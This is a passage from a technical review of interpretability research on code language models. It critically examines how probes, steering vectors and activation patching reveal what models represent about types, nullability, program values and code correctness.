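In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (2022), Troshin and Chirkova set harder tasks and compared each probe with a simple baseline. In one task, they inserted a line that prints a variable, and the probe had to tell whether the variable exists at that point or only inside an earlier block. With the 220-million-parameter CodeT5, the probe was wrong 1.4% of the time. The error rate was 4.6% for detecting whether a variable had been replaced with another from the same program, and 16.1% for identifying whether and how data flows from one token to another.

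The same method did badly on a task that depends on what a whole program computes. Troshin and Chirkova collected 934 Python solutions to one contest problem, deciding whether every character in a string has an identical neighbour. The contest had accepted 550 solutions and rejected 384. The probe on CodeT5 had an error rate of 22.8% in telling the two groups apart, and a baseline that only counts which tokens a program contains did almost as well. BERT did about as well as the code models. Troshin and Chirkova concluded that models trained on code encode its basic properties but lack a deeper understanding of what it does.

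For models of that generation this is probably right, though a single contest problem is a narrow test. The probe also used an average over all the tokens in a program, which could easily hide one wrong comparison sign. Some of the good results reflect knowledge that the developers had explicitly trained for. CodeT5's training included recognising and predicting variable names, and GraphCodeBERT, the model that did best on data flow, had been trained to predict data-flow links.

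### Types with and without annotations

Java requires programmers to declare types, as in `int n = 512`. Python lets them write `n: int = 512` or leave the annotation out. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, used this difference to test whether models represent types that nobody has written down. They generated 90,000 programs in three versions each: Java, annotated Python and unannotated Python. Each program contains two functions and a call with part of the function's name missing. In unannotated Python, an example could look like this:

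```
def f_a(s):
    return s.upper()

def f_b(k):
    return k > 0

n = 512
y = f_?(n)
```

The missing letter is b, because `upper` works only on strings and n is an integer. The call returns True or False, so y is a boolean. The programs use eight types: strings, booleans, integers, floats (numbers with a decimal point), and lists of each. Names and values are random and differ between versions, so a probe can't recognise a program it has seen in another language.

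The models were SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, and CodeLlama, with 7 billion. Gorgone and Carcassi took the hidden state at the position where the model has to fill the gap, and trained linear probes to recover the argument's type (integer in the example), the result's type (boolean) and the right function (`f_b`). The table gives the selectivity of the best layer, with CodeLlama first and SantaCoder second:

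| What the probe recovers | Stated maximum | Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of the argument | 87.5 | 87, 87 | 86, 86 | 84, 85 |
| Type of the result | 87.5 | 91, 83 | 83, 79 | 44, 40 |
| The right function | 50 | 50, 47 | 47, 43 | 12, 4 |

One Java score is above the stated maximum, so differences of a few points mean little. Selectivity is also a less demanding measure here than in Hewitt and Liang's version, because Gorgone and Carcassi drew a new random label each time instead of fixing one per word. Their control probes therefore had nothing to memorise and scored at about chance, so selectivity is roughly accuracy minus chance. For unannotated Python, this implies accuracies of about 97% for the argument's type, 53 to 57% for the result's type, and 54 to 62% for the function, where guessing gives 50%.

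The first of these figures is impressive, but achieving it may not require much inference. In the example, the argument's type is visible from the line `n = 512`, and the example that Gorgone and Carcassi print is similar. Digits indicate an integer, quotation marks a string, and square brackets a list. The model still has to bring this information to the gap, since the token there is the same in every program, but attention can do that by retrieving it from the line where `n` is assigned.

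Finding the function and the result's type takes more steps. The model has to infer from each function's body what it accepts, match that with the argument, and then work out what the chosen function returns. In Java much of this is unnecessary, because the result's type appears right before the gap, as in `boolean y = f_?(n)`. Without that declared type, the probes do little better than they could by ignoring which function fits the argument. A probe that could read both functions' return types but picked one at random would be right half the time, plus the times when the wrong function returned the same type. With eight equally common types chosen independently, that makes about 56%, close to the actual scores. The probes may have reached those scores in another way, for instance by recognising lists but not what is in them, which Gorgone and Carcassi observed in their error patterns. The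 scores are therefore no evidence that the models worked out which function to call.

### Transfer between languages

Gorgone and Carcassi also tested each probe on the versions it had not been trained on. If a probe trained on Python works on Java, the two languages must share some directions for types in the hidden states, and the probe can't depend on the exact tokens of either. For the argument's type, probes trained on unannotated Python had a selectivity of 47 on Java with CodeLlama and 73 with SantaCoder. Probes trained on Java had a selectivity of 73 and 64, respectively, on unannotated Python. All four figures are far above chance, although list types look different in the two languages.

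For the result's type, transfer worked in only one direction:

| Trained on | Tested on | CodeLlama | SantaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannotated Python | Unannotated Python | 44 | 40 |
| Unannotated Python | Annotated Python | 74 | 54 |
| Unannotated Python | Java | 45 | 53 |
| Java | Unannotated Python | 4 | 15 |

Probes trained on unannotated Python did better on annotated than on unannotated Python. So they had found real directions for types, even though their training examples were hard. In unannotated programs, the type itself was often missing. A probe trained on Java, where declarations state the types, found almost nothing in code without declarations.

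Gorgone and Carcassi conclude that "cross-lingual type representations emerge even from untyped code". Their results support this well for the argument's type but only partly for the result's type, where the directions carry over but the models often fail to put the right value there. The conclusion does not hold for the choice of function, where SantaCoder's probe was right 54% of the time. "Untyped" also describes only the programs given to the models and probes in the experiment. Both models were pretrained on plenty of code with declared types, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have learned about types without it.

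### Names that contradict types

A model could associate types with names, since programmers usually call an integer `count` and a string `name`. Random names remove this help. Gorgone and Carcassi went further and made every name misleading, so that a variable holding an integer might be called `var_str`. A type checker ignores names and would be unaffected. The probes' selectivity for the argument's type fell:

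| Trained and tested on | CodeLlama, random names | CodeLlama, misleading names | SantaCoder, random names | SantaCoder, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 87 | 74 | 87 | 71 |
| Annotated Python | 86 | 64 | 86 | 70 |
| Unannotated Python | 84 | 61 | 85 | 76 |

Even the lowest score, 61, corresponds to about 74% accuracy. A probe that followed the names would be wrong every time, so the hidden states mostly reflect the true type. But the names still interfere, even in Java, where the correct type is written next to the misleading name. They reduced transfer between languages more. The score of CodeLlama's Java probe on annotated Python fell from 77 to 36, which suggests that part of what the languages share is the association between words and types.

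These experiments meet only the weakest of the standards described earlier. Gorgone and Carcassi note that linear probes can't show that the models use the type information when they write code.

### Values that may be None

In Python, `None` represents the absence of a value. A function that searches a list may return `None` when it finds nothing, and a program that then adds 1 to the result crashes. A value that could be `None` is called nullable. Programmers have to track which values are nullable in almost any program, and type checkers can do part of this for them.

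Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern (2025), in *How Language Models Understand Nullability*, tested whether models track it too. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also published snapshots from different stages of training. The test is unprompted. It gives the model an unfinished program in which only some next lines are safe, such as this one:

```
def total(scores: list[Optional[int]]) -> int:
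    result = 0
    for s in scores:
```

The annotation `Optional[int]` means that each score is either an integer or None. If the model continues with `result += s`, the function will crash on the first missing score. If it continues with `if s is not None:`, it has allowed for missing scores. With `list[int]` in the first line, both continuations would be fine. A model that adds the check only when the annotation allows None is responding to something about `s`, rather than adding checks everywhere.

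The benchmark that Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern used at dmodel has 15 programs. A model can complete some of them safely by looking only at the function it is writing. In others, it has to follow the possibility of None from one function to another, for example when one function sometimes returns None and a second uses the result. Models learned the local rules first, and at that stage they met many of the requirements of Python's type checker but did not yet follow None across the program. Each program is worth almost 7 percentage points, so the benchmark can show this order but can't measure small differences between models.

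The order agrees with the results on types, although the models and tests differ. Gorgone and Carcassi's probes easily identified an argument's type when its value was written out nearby, but performed worse when the type depended on what two other functions accept and return.

Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern then trained a probe to predict whether a variable is nullable at each point where a program reads it. They found that models develop an internal representation of nullability as they get larger and train for longer. The comparison over training is more useful than the comparison across sizes, because larger models have longer hidden states, which give a probe more numbers to work with. A model's hidden states stay the same length throughout its training, so if the same kind of probe works better on later snapshots, the improvement must come from what the model has learned.

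Critics of the study raised an objection much like Bender and Koller's, that training on program text can't teach a model what nullability means. On their account, the model has learned that tokens such as `Optional` tend to precede tokens such as `is not None`, and it would have learned the same pattern whatever those tokens meant.

As an argument about meaning, this proves too much, because it also applies to a type checker, which never runs the program and would work just as well if its author believed the story about poison. A type checker is reliable because it applies the right rules to every program, including those with unfamiliar names and long chains of function calls. A model that did the same would capture everything about nullability that can be learned without running the code.

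The objection is a good criticism of the evidence. A probe for nullable variables could score well by detecting the word `Optional` nearby, and a model could write the right check by relying on the same word. This explanation is less plausible for programs in which None passes from one function to another, particularly if they have no annotations. A stricter test would use wrong annotations, just as Gorgone and Carcassi used misleading names. If a function is annotated `Optional[int]` but always returns an integer, a probe that still classifies the result as nullable is basing its output on the annotation and not the values.

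### Correcting wrong types by steering

Interventions also provide evidence about types. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) had models fill in missing type annotations in real GitHub programs written in Python or TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional types. They started with annotations that a model predicted correctly, then randomly renamed variables, renamed types, and deleted other annotations, without changing what the program did, until the model got the type wrong. In one 70-line Python program, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change a model's answer from the correct `dict` to `Repository`, a type it had made up.

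Lucchetti and Guha proposed that such errors occur because the model has a robust way of predicting types, but unusual-looking code fails to activate it. The errors could also mean that the model relied on names and never inferred types from the code. To test their proposal by steering the model, they saved the hidden state at the last token before the missing type in both the original and edited versions of each program. For each layer, they subtracted the edited version's state from the original's and averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to get the steering vector.

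They added these vectors at five neighbouring layers while the model processed edited programs that had not been used to compute the vectors. Each test set contained 100 programs that the model had got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. No type appeared more than four times.

Across five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, steering in the middle layers corrected 50 to 60% of the wrong types in TypeScript when the programs contained all kinds of edits. When the only edits were renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always corrected fewer types than steering did.

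The vector is the same for every program in a test set, whether the right answer is `str`, `int` or a programmer-defined type, so it can't supply the answer. The answer must have come from the edited program or the model's memory, and the model must have been able to use it once its hidden states shifted. Neither a probe nor the model's original answers, which were all wrong, could have shown this.

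An earlier version of the study, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives figures for each kind of edit, along with results for vectors from the other language and for random vectors. These are the percentages of wrong types corrected in StarCoderBase-1B, an open code model:

| Edit | Python programs: Python vector | TypeScript vector | Random vector | TypeScript programs: TypeScript vector | Python vector | Random vector |
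|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Annotations removed | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Variables renamed | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| All kinds | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

For renamed types, the right vector corrects most errors, while a random one corrects few. The right vector works about equally well whichever language it came from. The later version found similar transfer in all five models, which is consistent with the shared directions in the Java and Python probes.

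For renamed variables, however, the evidence of a robust mechanism is weak. In TypeScript, the computed vector corrected 29% of errors and a random one 26%, while the vector from Python did worse than the random one. The gap was clearer in the larger StarCoderBase-7B, at 26% against 9%, but about three quarters of its errors remained. Renaming is the edit that matters most for whether models infer types from how a variable is used, because it removes only the hint in the name and leaves the use unchanged.

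In some of the remaining errors, the model's type differed from the programmer's but the program still passed the type checker. For example, a model may answer `any`, which permits every type, or `dict` where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering worked less well where more of the original wrong answers had passed the type checker (a correlation of -0.69). Lucchetti and Guha infer that steering turns type prediction on but doesn't make the predicted types more precise.

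Whether steering activates type inference is less certain. Each pair of programs used to build the vector contains an ordinary program and a strange-looking one, so the vector may partly encode "this is ordinary code". Adding it could then make the model less likely to invent types that match the strange names nearby. Most of the models were also trained on the original programs, so making an edited program look familiar could help a model recall the annotation. The vector's success in another language is compatible with either explanation.

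A more specific intervention could separate these possibilities. An experimenter could take a newly written program, which the model can't have memorised, and replace the direction for "integer" with the one for "string". They could then check whether the model writes `str` and whether it picks a function that accepts strings. This would test whether the model uses the type representations that probes find.

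## Following the answer to a short program through the layers

A type checker can find a variable's type from the text of a program, but finding the variable's final value usually requires working through the code line by line. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing to Resolution*, looked for these final values at every layer of ordinary pretrained models. They distinguish whether an answer is available, meaning an outside classifier can read it from a hidden state, from whether it is ready, meaning the model's own remaining layers can produce it from that state.

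### Programs with one-digit answers

The researchers generated 24,300 short Python programs, 4,050 in each of six families. Every program ends by asking for the value of one variable, and the answer is always a single digit. The simplest ones look like this:

```
start = 4

def adjust(n):
    return n + 3

total = adjust(start)
# The value of total is "
```

The answer is 7. Because the prompt stops at an opening quotation mark, the next token should be the answer, and the model has to find it in one pass. The families are:

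- value tracking: a digit passes unchanged through functions, containers or objects
- computing: the program does several steps of arithmetic
- conditional: the program chooses between branches
- function call: each function changes the value before returning it, as in the example
- loop: the program repeats a calculation two to four times
- unrolled loop: the same calculations, with each repetition written out as its own lines

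The study covers sixteen open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model from Alibaba whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27.

### Two readings of the same hidden state

Chen and colleagues saved the hidden state of the last token, the quotation mark, at every layer. They trained a separate linear probe for each model, family and layer to classify that state as one of the ten digits or as "not a single digit". Without the extra class, the probe would have to output a digit even when the hidden state contained none. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe's accuracy at its best layer was 95.7% for value-tracking programs but only 72.2% for function-call programs.

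The second method, context-stripped decoding, lets the model do the reading. For each layer, the experimenters

1. run the model on the whole program and save the last token's hidden state at that layer;
2. start another run on the final line alone, `# The value of total is "`, without any of the code;
3. replace the last token's hidden state at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish; and
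4. subtract the scores that the model gives when it reads the final line with nothing replaced.

In terms of the logits $z$, the scores that softmax later turns into probabilities, the last step is

$$z_{\text{decoded}} = z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{bare line}}$$

The subtraction removes any preference for particular digits that the final line creates by itself. The digit with the highest remaining score is the decoded answer. The model can't attend to the code in this second run, so any information about the program must come from the transplanted state.

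Two landmarks follow from these readings. The first is the earliest layer at which the probe names the right digit, which makes the answer available. The second is the earliest layer at which the probe and the decoding are both right, which makes it ready. For the program above, the readings might look like this. They are invented, but the landmarks are close to the averages for function calls:

| Layer | Probe | Context-stripped decoding | Landmark |
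|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not a digit | 0 | |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | available |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | ready |
| 27 | 7 | 7 | |

If the model then outputs 7, the program counts as Resolved. If it outputs something else after reaching the second landmark, such as 5, the program is Overprocessed. The other two outcomes apply when the readings are never both right at the same layer. The program is Misresolved if the decoding gives its answer with high confidence over the last quarter of the layers, and Unresolved if the confidence stays low. In 2.7% of programs the probe never found the right digit, and the percentages below exclude them.

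### Answers that form late, or form and disappear

These are the outcomes for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in per cent:

| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Conditional | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loop | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |
| Function call | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
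| Computing | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| All | 41.5 | 26.4 | 8.5 | 23.7 |

For programs that reached both landmarks, the landmarks were on average 10.7 layers apart, or 38% of the model's depth. Averages for the sixteen models ranged from 24% to 42%. On this account, a model uses a large share of its layers to convert an answer it already has into a form it can output.

Nested function calls were especially hard. As the number of nested levels rose from one to three, the share of Resolved programs fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, and most of the failures were Unresolved. In value-tracking programs with the same kind of nesting, the share fell only from 77.5% to 63.4%. The function-call programs also change the value at each level, so the problem seems to be calculating across functions rather than following a value through them. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the function-call drop to the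 indirection of passing a value through functions.

When the number of arithmetic steps in the computing family rose from two to four, Resolved programs fell from 42.6% to 12.6% and Overprocessed ones rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. In Overprocessed programs, the right answer appeared at some layer, but the model then output something else. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-Coder models, Unresolved programs fell from 44.3% to 14.0%, while Overprocessed ones barely changed, from 33.3% to 31.1%.

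### Doubts about the landmarks

The first landmark comes early. The probe was already right at layer 0 in at least half of the loop programs, and the median for the other families was layer 1 or 2. A model is very unlikely to have run a loop or several nested functions by then, so the probe could be using simpler clues. Answers to loop programs cluster between 3 and 6 and tend to grow with the number of repetitions, which the code often states.

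One lucky guess by the probe, at any layer, is also enough to set the landmark. If a probe guessed right a fifth of the time, independently at each layer, its first correct guess would come at layer 4 on average, even if the model had computed nothing. The actual average across the six families is 3.9. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. Chen and colleagues reply that the probe's average confidence in the right digit has risen above chance by this depth, but uneven answer frequencies could also explain that. The study has no control task like Hewitt and Liang's, so the 10.7 layers may well overstate the gap between the model computing an answer and being able to use it.

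The Overprocessed category has a similar weakness, because the two readings need to agree on the right digit at only one layer. When the researchers also required the probe to be at least 30% confident, about 21% of programs across all models, most of the category, moved from Overprocessed to Unresolved. Many of the answers that seemed to form and disappear may never have formed securely.

The second landmark can also miss answers. The model was right on 1,460 of the 8,255 programs that never reached it. At the last layer, context-stripped decoding found the right digit in only 28.4% of those 1,460. Chen and colleagues infer that the model needs the code as context to decode the others, but this can't explain the misses at the last layer, because no later layers remain that could use the code. Decoding there is just the model's own logits minus the baseline, so either the subtraction or the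 way the method scores non-digits must be causing the disagreement and making some programs count as failures.

### Moving, restoring and rescuing answers

Chen and colleagues also intervened on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They first took hidden states from around the second landmark, put them into the neutral prompt `# The value of x is "`, and counted how often the model wrote the original program's answer:

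| Family | 2 to 8 layers before | At the landmark | 2 to 4 layers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value tracking | 5.1% | 31.5% | 50.9% |
| Computing | 5.6% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Conditional | 17.2% | 43.9% | 50.5% |
| Function call | 4.9% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| Loop | 9.9% | 19.8% | 26.6% |
| Unrolled loop | 13.3% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

The jump at the landmark is real but not very informative, because the test is almost the same as the one that defines the landmark. The neutral prompt differs at most in the variable's name, and there is no subtraction or restriction to digits. More strikingly, the answer failed to transfer for about 70% of programs at the same layer where context-stripped decoding had just succeeded. Whether an answer counts as ready evidently depends a good deal on the artificial prompt and the scoring.

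For Overprocessed programs, the researchers tried to restore the lost answer within the original run. They mixed the hidden state from the second landmark into the one two layers later:

$$h' = 0.7\,h_{\text{original}} + 0.3\,h_{\text{landmark}}$$

Mixing a hidden state from an earlier layer into a later one produced the right answer in 47.8% of 289 programs. Replacing the later state completely worked in only 10.4%, mainly because hidden states from earlier layers are much shorter vectors. In a control test on programs the model had already answered correctly, the same mixture left between 60% (computing) and 96% (value tracking) of the answers correct, so it also made some correct answers wrong.

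The 47.8% probably overstates how many answers the mixture itself restored. The experimenters chose the answer from the ten digits only, although the model's original output could be any token. In a separate sample of 112 Overprocessed programs, 28 of the wrong outputs were not digits. Restricting the choice to digits could have corrected some such programs without any change to the hidden state.

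For Unresolved programs, the researchers mixed the hidden state from the first landmark into one of the last few layers, again at 30%. Depending on the family, this gave the right answer in 22 to 38% of cases, and at least 84% of the control programs stayed correct. The control result is reassuring, but the 22 to 38% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because programs are classed as Unresolved by their readings and the model's output may already be right. Among all programs that never reached the second landmark, it was already right in 11 to 41%, depending on the family. Unless the researchers left those programs out, they account for part of the apparent improvement.

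In most of the Overprocessed programs examined, the wrong digit overtook the right one in layers 22 to 27, and at layer 22 attention was always responsible. A more specific intervention, on 53 programs where attention was responsible, removed the part of its output that favoured the wrong digit over the right one. This restored the right answer in 17.0% of them, while removing a random direction restored none. In CodeLlama, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, however, the feed-forward layers did most of the overwriting.

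### Why a loop can be easier than the same steps written out

The loop and unrolled-loop families allow a closer comparison, because they contain the same calculations. Here is a pair of this kind:

```
def advance(turns, p, q):
    for k in range(turns):
        p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

total = advance(4, 3, 4)
```

```
def advance():
    p = 3
    q = 4
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
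    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    return p

total = advance()
```

Both programs give 5. On programs like these, with two variables that update each other, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved 33.5% of the loops but only 14.6% of the unrolled versions. The unrolled versions look easier because there is no loop to keep track of.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the loop syntax gives the model a scaffold. If so, it helps only with longer runs. Across all kinds of loop, the model resolved fewer loops than unrolled versions at two repetitions (36.2% against 46.1%) and more at four (24.9% against 11.8%). A simpler reason may be that, in the pair above, the loop version states the number of repetitions as a digit and puts all the starting values in its last line, close to the question. In the unrolled version, the model has to count identical lines and look further back for the values.

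To find where the difference arises, the researchers compared 107 pairs of two-variable programs. The runs were nearly identical up to layer 21. After that, the right digit's logit rose faster in the loop version, and the gap peaked at 2.76 at layer 26. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could split the gap between attention and feed-forward outputs. At layer 26, the feed-forward part contributed 1.35 and attention almost nothing.

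The unrolled version was originally wrong in 70 of the pairs. In these, the researchers copied outputs from the loop version, its "twin", into the run on the unrolled program:

| What they copied | Rise in the right digit's logit | Share of logit gap closed | Outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin's feed-forward outputs, layers 25 and 26 | 0.87 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Twin's feed-forward output, layer 26 | 0.47 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
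| Twin's attention output, layer 26 | 0.17 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Another program's feed-forward output, layer 26 | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

In the first row, most of the gap closes, but 57 of the 70 answers are still wrong. Both can be true because the model outputs whichever token has the highest logit. If the other logits stay the same, raising the right digit's logit by 0.87 makes that digit about 2.4 times as likely relative to any other token. A wrong digit that had been three times as likely as the right one would still have the higher logit.

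Closing the gap also makes the model's answer for the unrolled program only as good as its answer for the twin, which may have been wrong too. The study doesn't report how many twins the model answered correctly. If it was about a third, as for two-variable loops in general, even a perfect transplant would have corrected only about 23 of the 70, and 13 would be a respectable result.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the late feed-forward layers contribute to the right digit's score, but weak evidence that they explain why the model gets one version right and the other wrong. The 13 corrections also lack a matching control, since the researchers copied outputs from unrelated programs only at layer 26, where even the twin's output corrected just one answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which patches hidden states for code with conflicting cues to its meaning,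 repeats a warning from earlier work that patching shows a causal contribution in a particular set-up but does not fully explain the model's algorithm.

Twins have the same answer, so the feed-forward layers might only be delivering a digit that the model worked out elsewhere. Testing the calculation itself would mean changing an intermediate value, such as `p` after the second repetition, and checking whether the output changes to match. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a suitable technique, swapping only the part of the hidden state that lies in a learned subspace, but uses it to change a model's verdict on whether a program is correct.

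Chen and colleagues looked only for final answers, so their results can't show whether the model passed through the right program states. The programs are also short, and each tests a single construct. The answers are single digits, so they are easy to guess and always fit in one token. A string or a six-digit number may take several tokens, and the model could still be computing the later ones after it has written the first.

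### Causal evidence from other pretrained models

"Overprocessed" suggests that the later layers destroy the right answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple example of why finding the right answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one doesn't prove this. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1. A model always gives 0 a logit of 0, and gives 1 a logit of -1 when 1 is right and -2 when it is wrong, so it always answers 0. A probe could find the right answer behind every error, but so could anyone who looked at the model's logits. The information has reached the output, but 0 always has the higher logit.

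They tested for such a loss in Pythia-1.4B. The model read six pairs of words, then some filler, and had to say which word belonged with a given one. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, a classifier reading the final hidden state did no better than one reading only the logits of the candidate answers. With 20 training examples per answer, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. In a similar test on code, six models had to track a Python variable. Probes again recovered values that the models got wrong, but never did better than the models' own logits.

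Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering results on the word pairs are stronger than the rescue rates for code, because they include a random control and count the damage to correct answers. These are the numbers of errors that steering corrected in the fully trained models:

| Model | Errors | Steered towards the right answer | Steered towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
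| Pythia-1.4B | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

Steering Pythia-1.4B towards the probe's answer whenever its own answer differed raised its accuracy on all trials from 32.3% to 75.3%. So specific directions in a pretrained model can control which of several stored items it retrieves. Following a program that updates its variables requires this kind of retrieval, but also calculations that the word pairs do not test. The researchers add that the unmodified model might not use the same directions.

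Steering has been less successful with the roles that variables play over a whole run. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven roles, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value found so far, in five pretrained models. Linear probes separated variables that had a role from similar ones that lacked it with an AUC of about 0.91, and renaming the variables made little difference. But when an edit removed the role, the probes still classified 68 to 71% of the edited examples as having it. The researchers then steered models while the models were writing programs, which often changed the variables' roles but also made the programs less likely to be correct. When the researchers counted only role changes in programs that passed their tests, steering had no clear overall advantage over random directions.

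The clearest causal account for code still comes from the small model that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch to follow chains of variables. They swapped the directions that carry numbers, and they also traced the steps along the chain to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. One head in layer 6 carried out most of the first step, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 carried out most of the second and third.

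## Internal signals of whether code is correct, in single functions and in coding agents

Each program in the last section had a single digit as its right answer, but most code has no single answer that a probe could be trained to detect. A function is correct if it does what the programmer asked for on every input, so judging it requires knowing both the request and how the function behaves. In practice, researchers count a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. This gives them a yes-or-no label for any program they can run, and several groups have looked for that label in models' hidden states.

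### Three readings of the same program

One task in HumanEval asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Here are two attempts, with simplified names. The first is wrong and the second is right:

```
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += lst[i]
    return total
```

```
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
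```

Python counts positions from 0, so in the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the even positions hold 5 and 7, and the answer is 12. The first function starts at position 1 and returns 1.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared three ways of using a model to tell such programs apart. The first is the average log-probability of the program's tokens. The second is the model's stated confidence. They asked it to rate the program's correctness on a seven-level scale, or to say whether the program is correct, and took into account how probable each reply was. The third is a direction in the model's hidden states. CodeLlama gave a higher probability to the wrong function above than to the right one, and its stated confidence didn't rank the right one first either, but the direction in its hidden states did.

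The failure of token probability is not very surprising. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the programs that score 80% are correct. The probability of a whole program can't be calibrated in this sense, because the model spreads its probability over many ways of writing the same thing. At 0.98 per token, a program of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.13 even if it is certainly correct. Averaging the probability per token still favours common wording. Ribeiro and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found code models' probabilities poorly calibrated. Their own experiment tests a weaker property, whether correct programs score higher than incorrect ones.

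To find the direction, they paired each task's reference solution with a failed attempt and applied principal component analysis to the differences between the two programs' hidden states at the last token. For each new task, they then gave the model the reference solution and three failed attempts by other language models, and picked the program with the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, though the study's random picks did slightly better. The table gives the range, in per cent, over four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. BigCodeBench is a benchmark of harder tasks that use external libraries.

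| Reading | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 27.5 | 30.6 |
| Token probability | 5 to 6 | 21 to 37 |
| Stated confidence, seven levels | 25 to 38 | 7 to 41 |
| Stated confidence, true or false | 24 to 41 | 7 to 27 |
| Hidden-state direction | 50 to 56 | 41 to 61 |

The direction clearly scores best in the table. Token probability picked the right program only 5 to 6% of the time, far below the roughly 25% expected by chance. This is probably because language models wrote all the wrong programs, while the right one was always the benchmark's own solution, and models tend to assign higher probability to model-written code. A direction could therefore pick the right program by detecting whether a model wrote it, without detecting any fault.

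### Ranking a model's own attempts

A second experiment removes this shortcut by comparing only programs written by the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues had each model write ten programs per task, ranked them by each score, and checked whether the top one passed the tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the top-ranked program was correct, using directions derived either from pairs in the same benchmark or from a handful of synthetic tasks for which a language model had written both the right and the wrong solutions.

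| Benchmark and model | Random | Token probability | Direction, same benchmark | Direction, synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 80.2 |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
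| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The direction learned from benchmark pairs, which did so well in the four-way test, does worse than a random pick on BigCodeBench for all four models. On HumanEval it averages 56.4%, against 53.7% for random picks and 57.5% for token probability. The direction learned from synthetic pairs averages 59.5% on HumanEval and also beats random picks on average on BigCodeBench. This pattern would be expected if the first direction reflected authorship, which could not be learned from the synthetic pairs.

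The study's summary sounds more favourable. It reports that the best version of the ranking improved on a single attempt by 21.3% on HumanEval and 51.1% on BigCodeBench, in relative terms. These gains evidently include results for lists of several candidates, because putting the candidates in random order also gave a gain of 32.5% on BigCodeBench, and a list of five programs is more likely to contain a correct one than a single attempt. The 51.1% gain should therefore be compared with 32.5%, and it comes from the best of three directions. The researchers note that only a few of the differences in ranking were statistically significant.

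### One direction or many

Ribeiro and colleagues fitted the direction on prompts that contained only the task and the code, but in the four-way test the prompt asked the model to "consider the amount of correctness". The hidden state in that test may therefore partly reflect an answer the model was about to give.

A follow-up from August 2026, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, shows that the prompt doesn't need to ask about correctness. It repeated the four-way test with the same models and benchmarks, but varied how the direction was computed, which hidden state it used, the wording of the prompts, and the source of the fitting pairs, for a total of 576 combinations counting models and benchmarks. The best setting on BigCodeBench used a prompt that doesn't mention correctness. It averaged each program's hidden states over its tokens, then took the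 difference between the averages for right and wrong programs as the direction. This setting was right 71 to 77% of the time.

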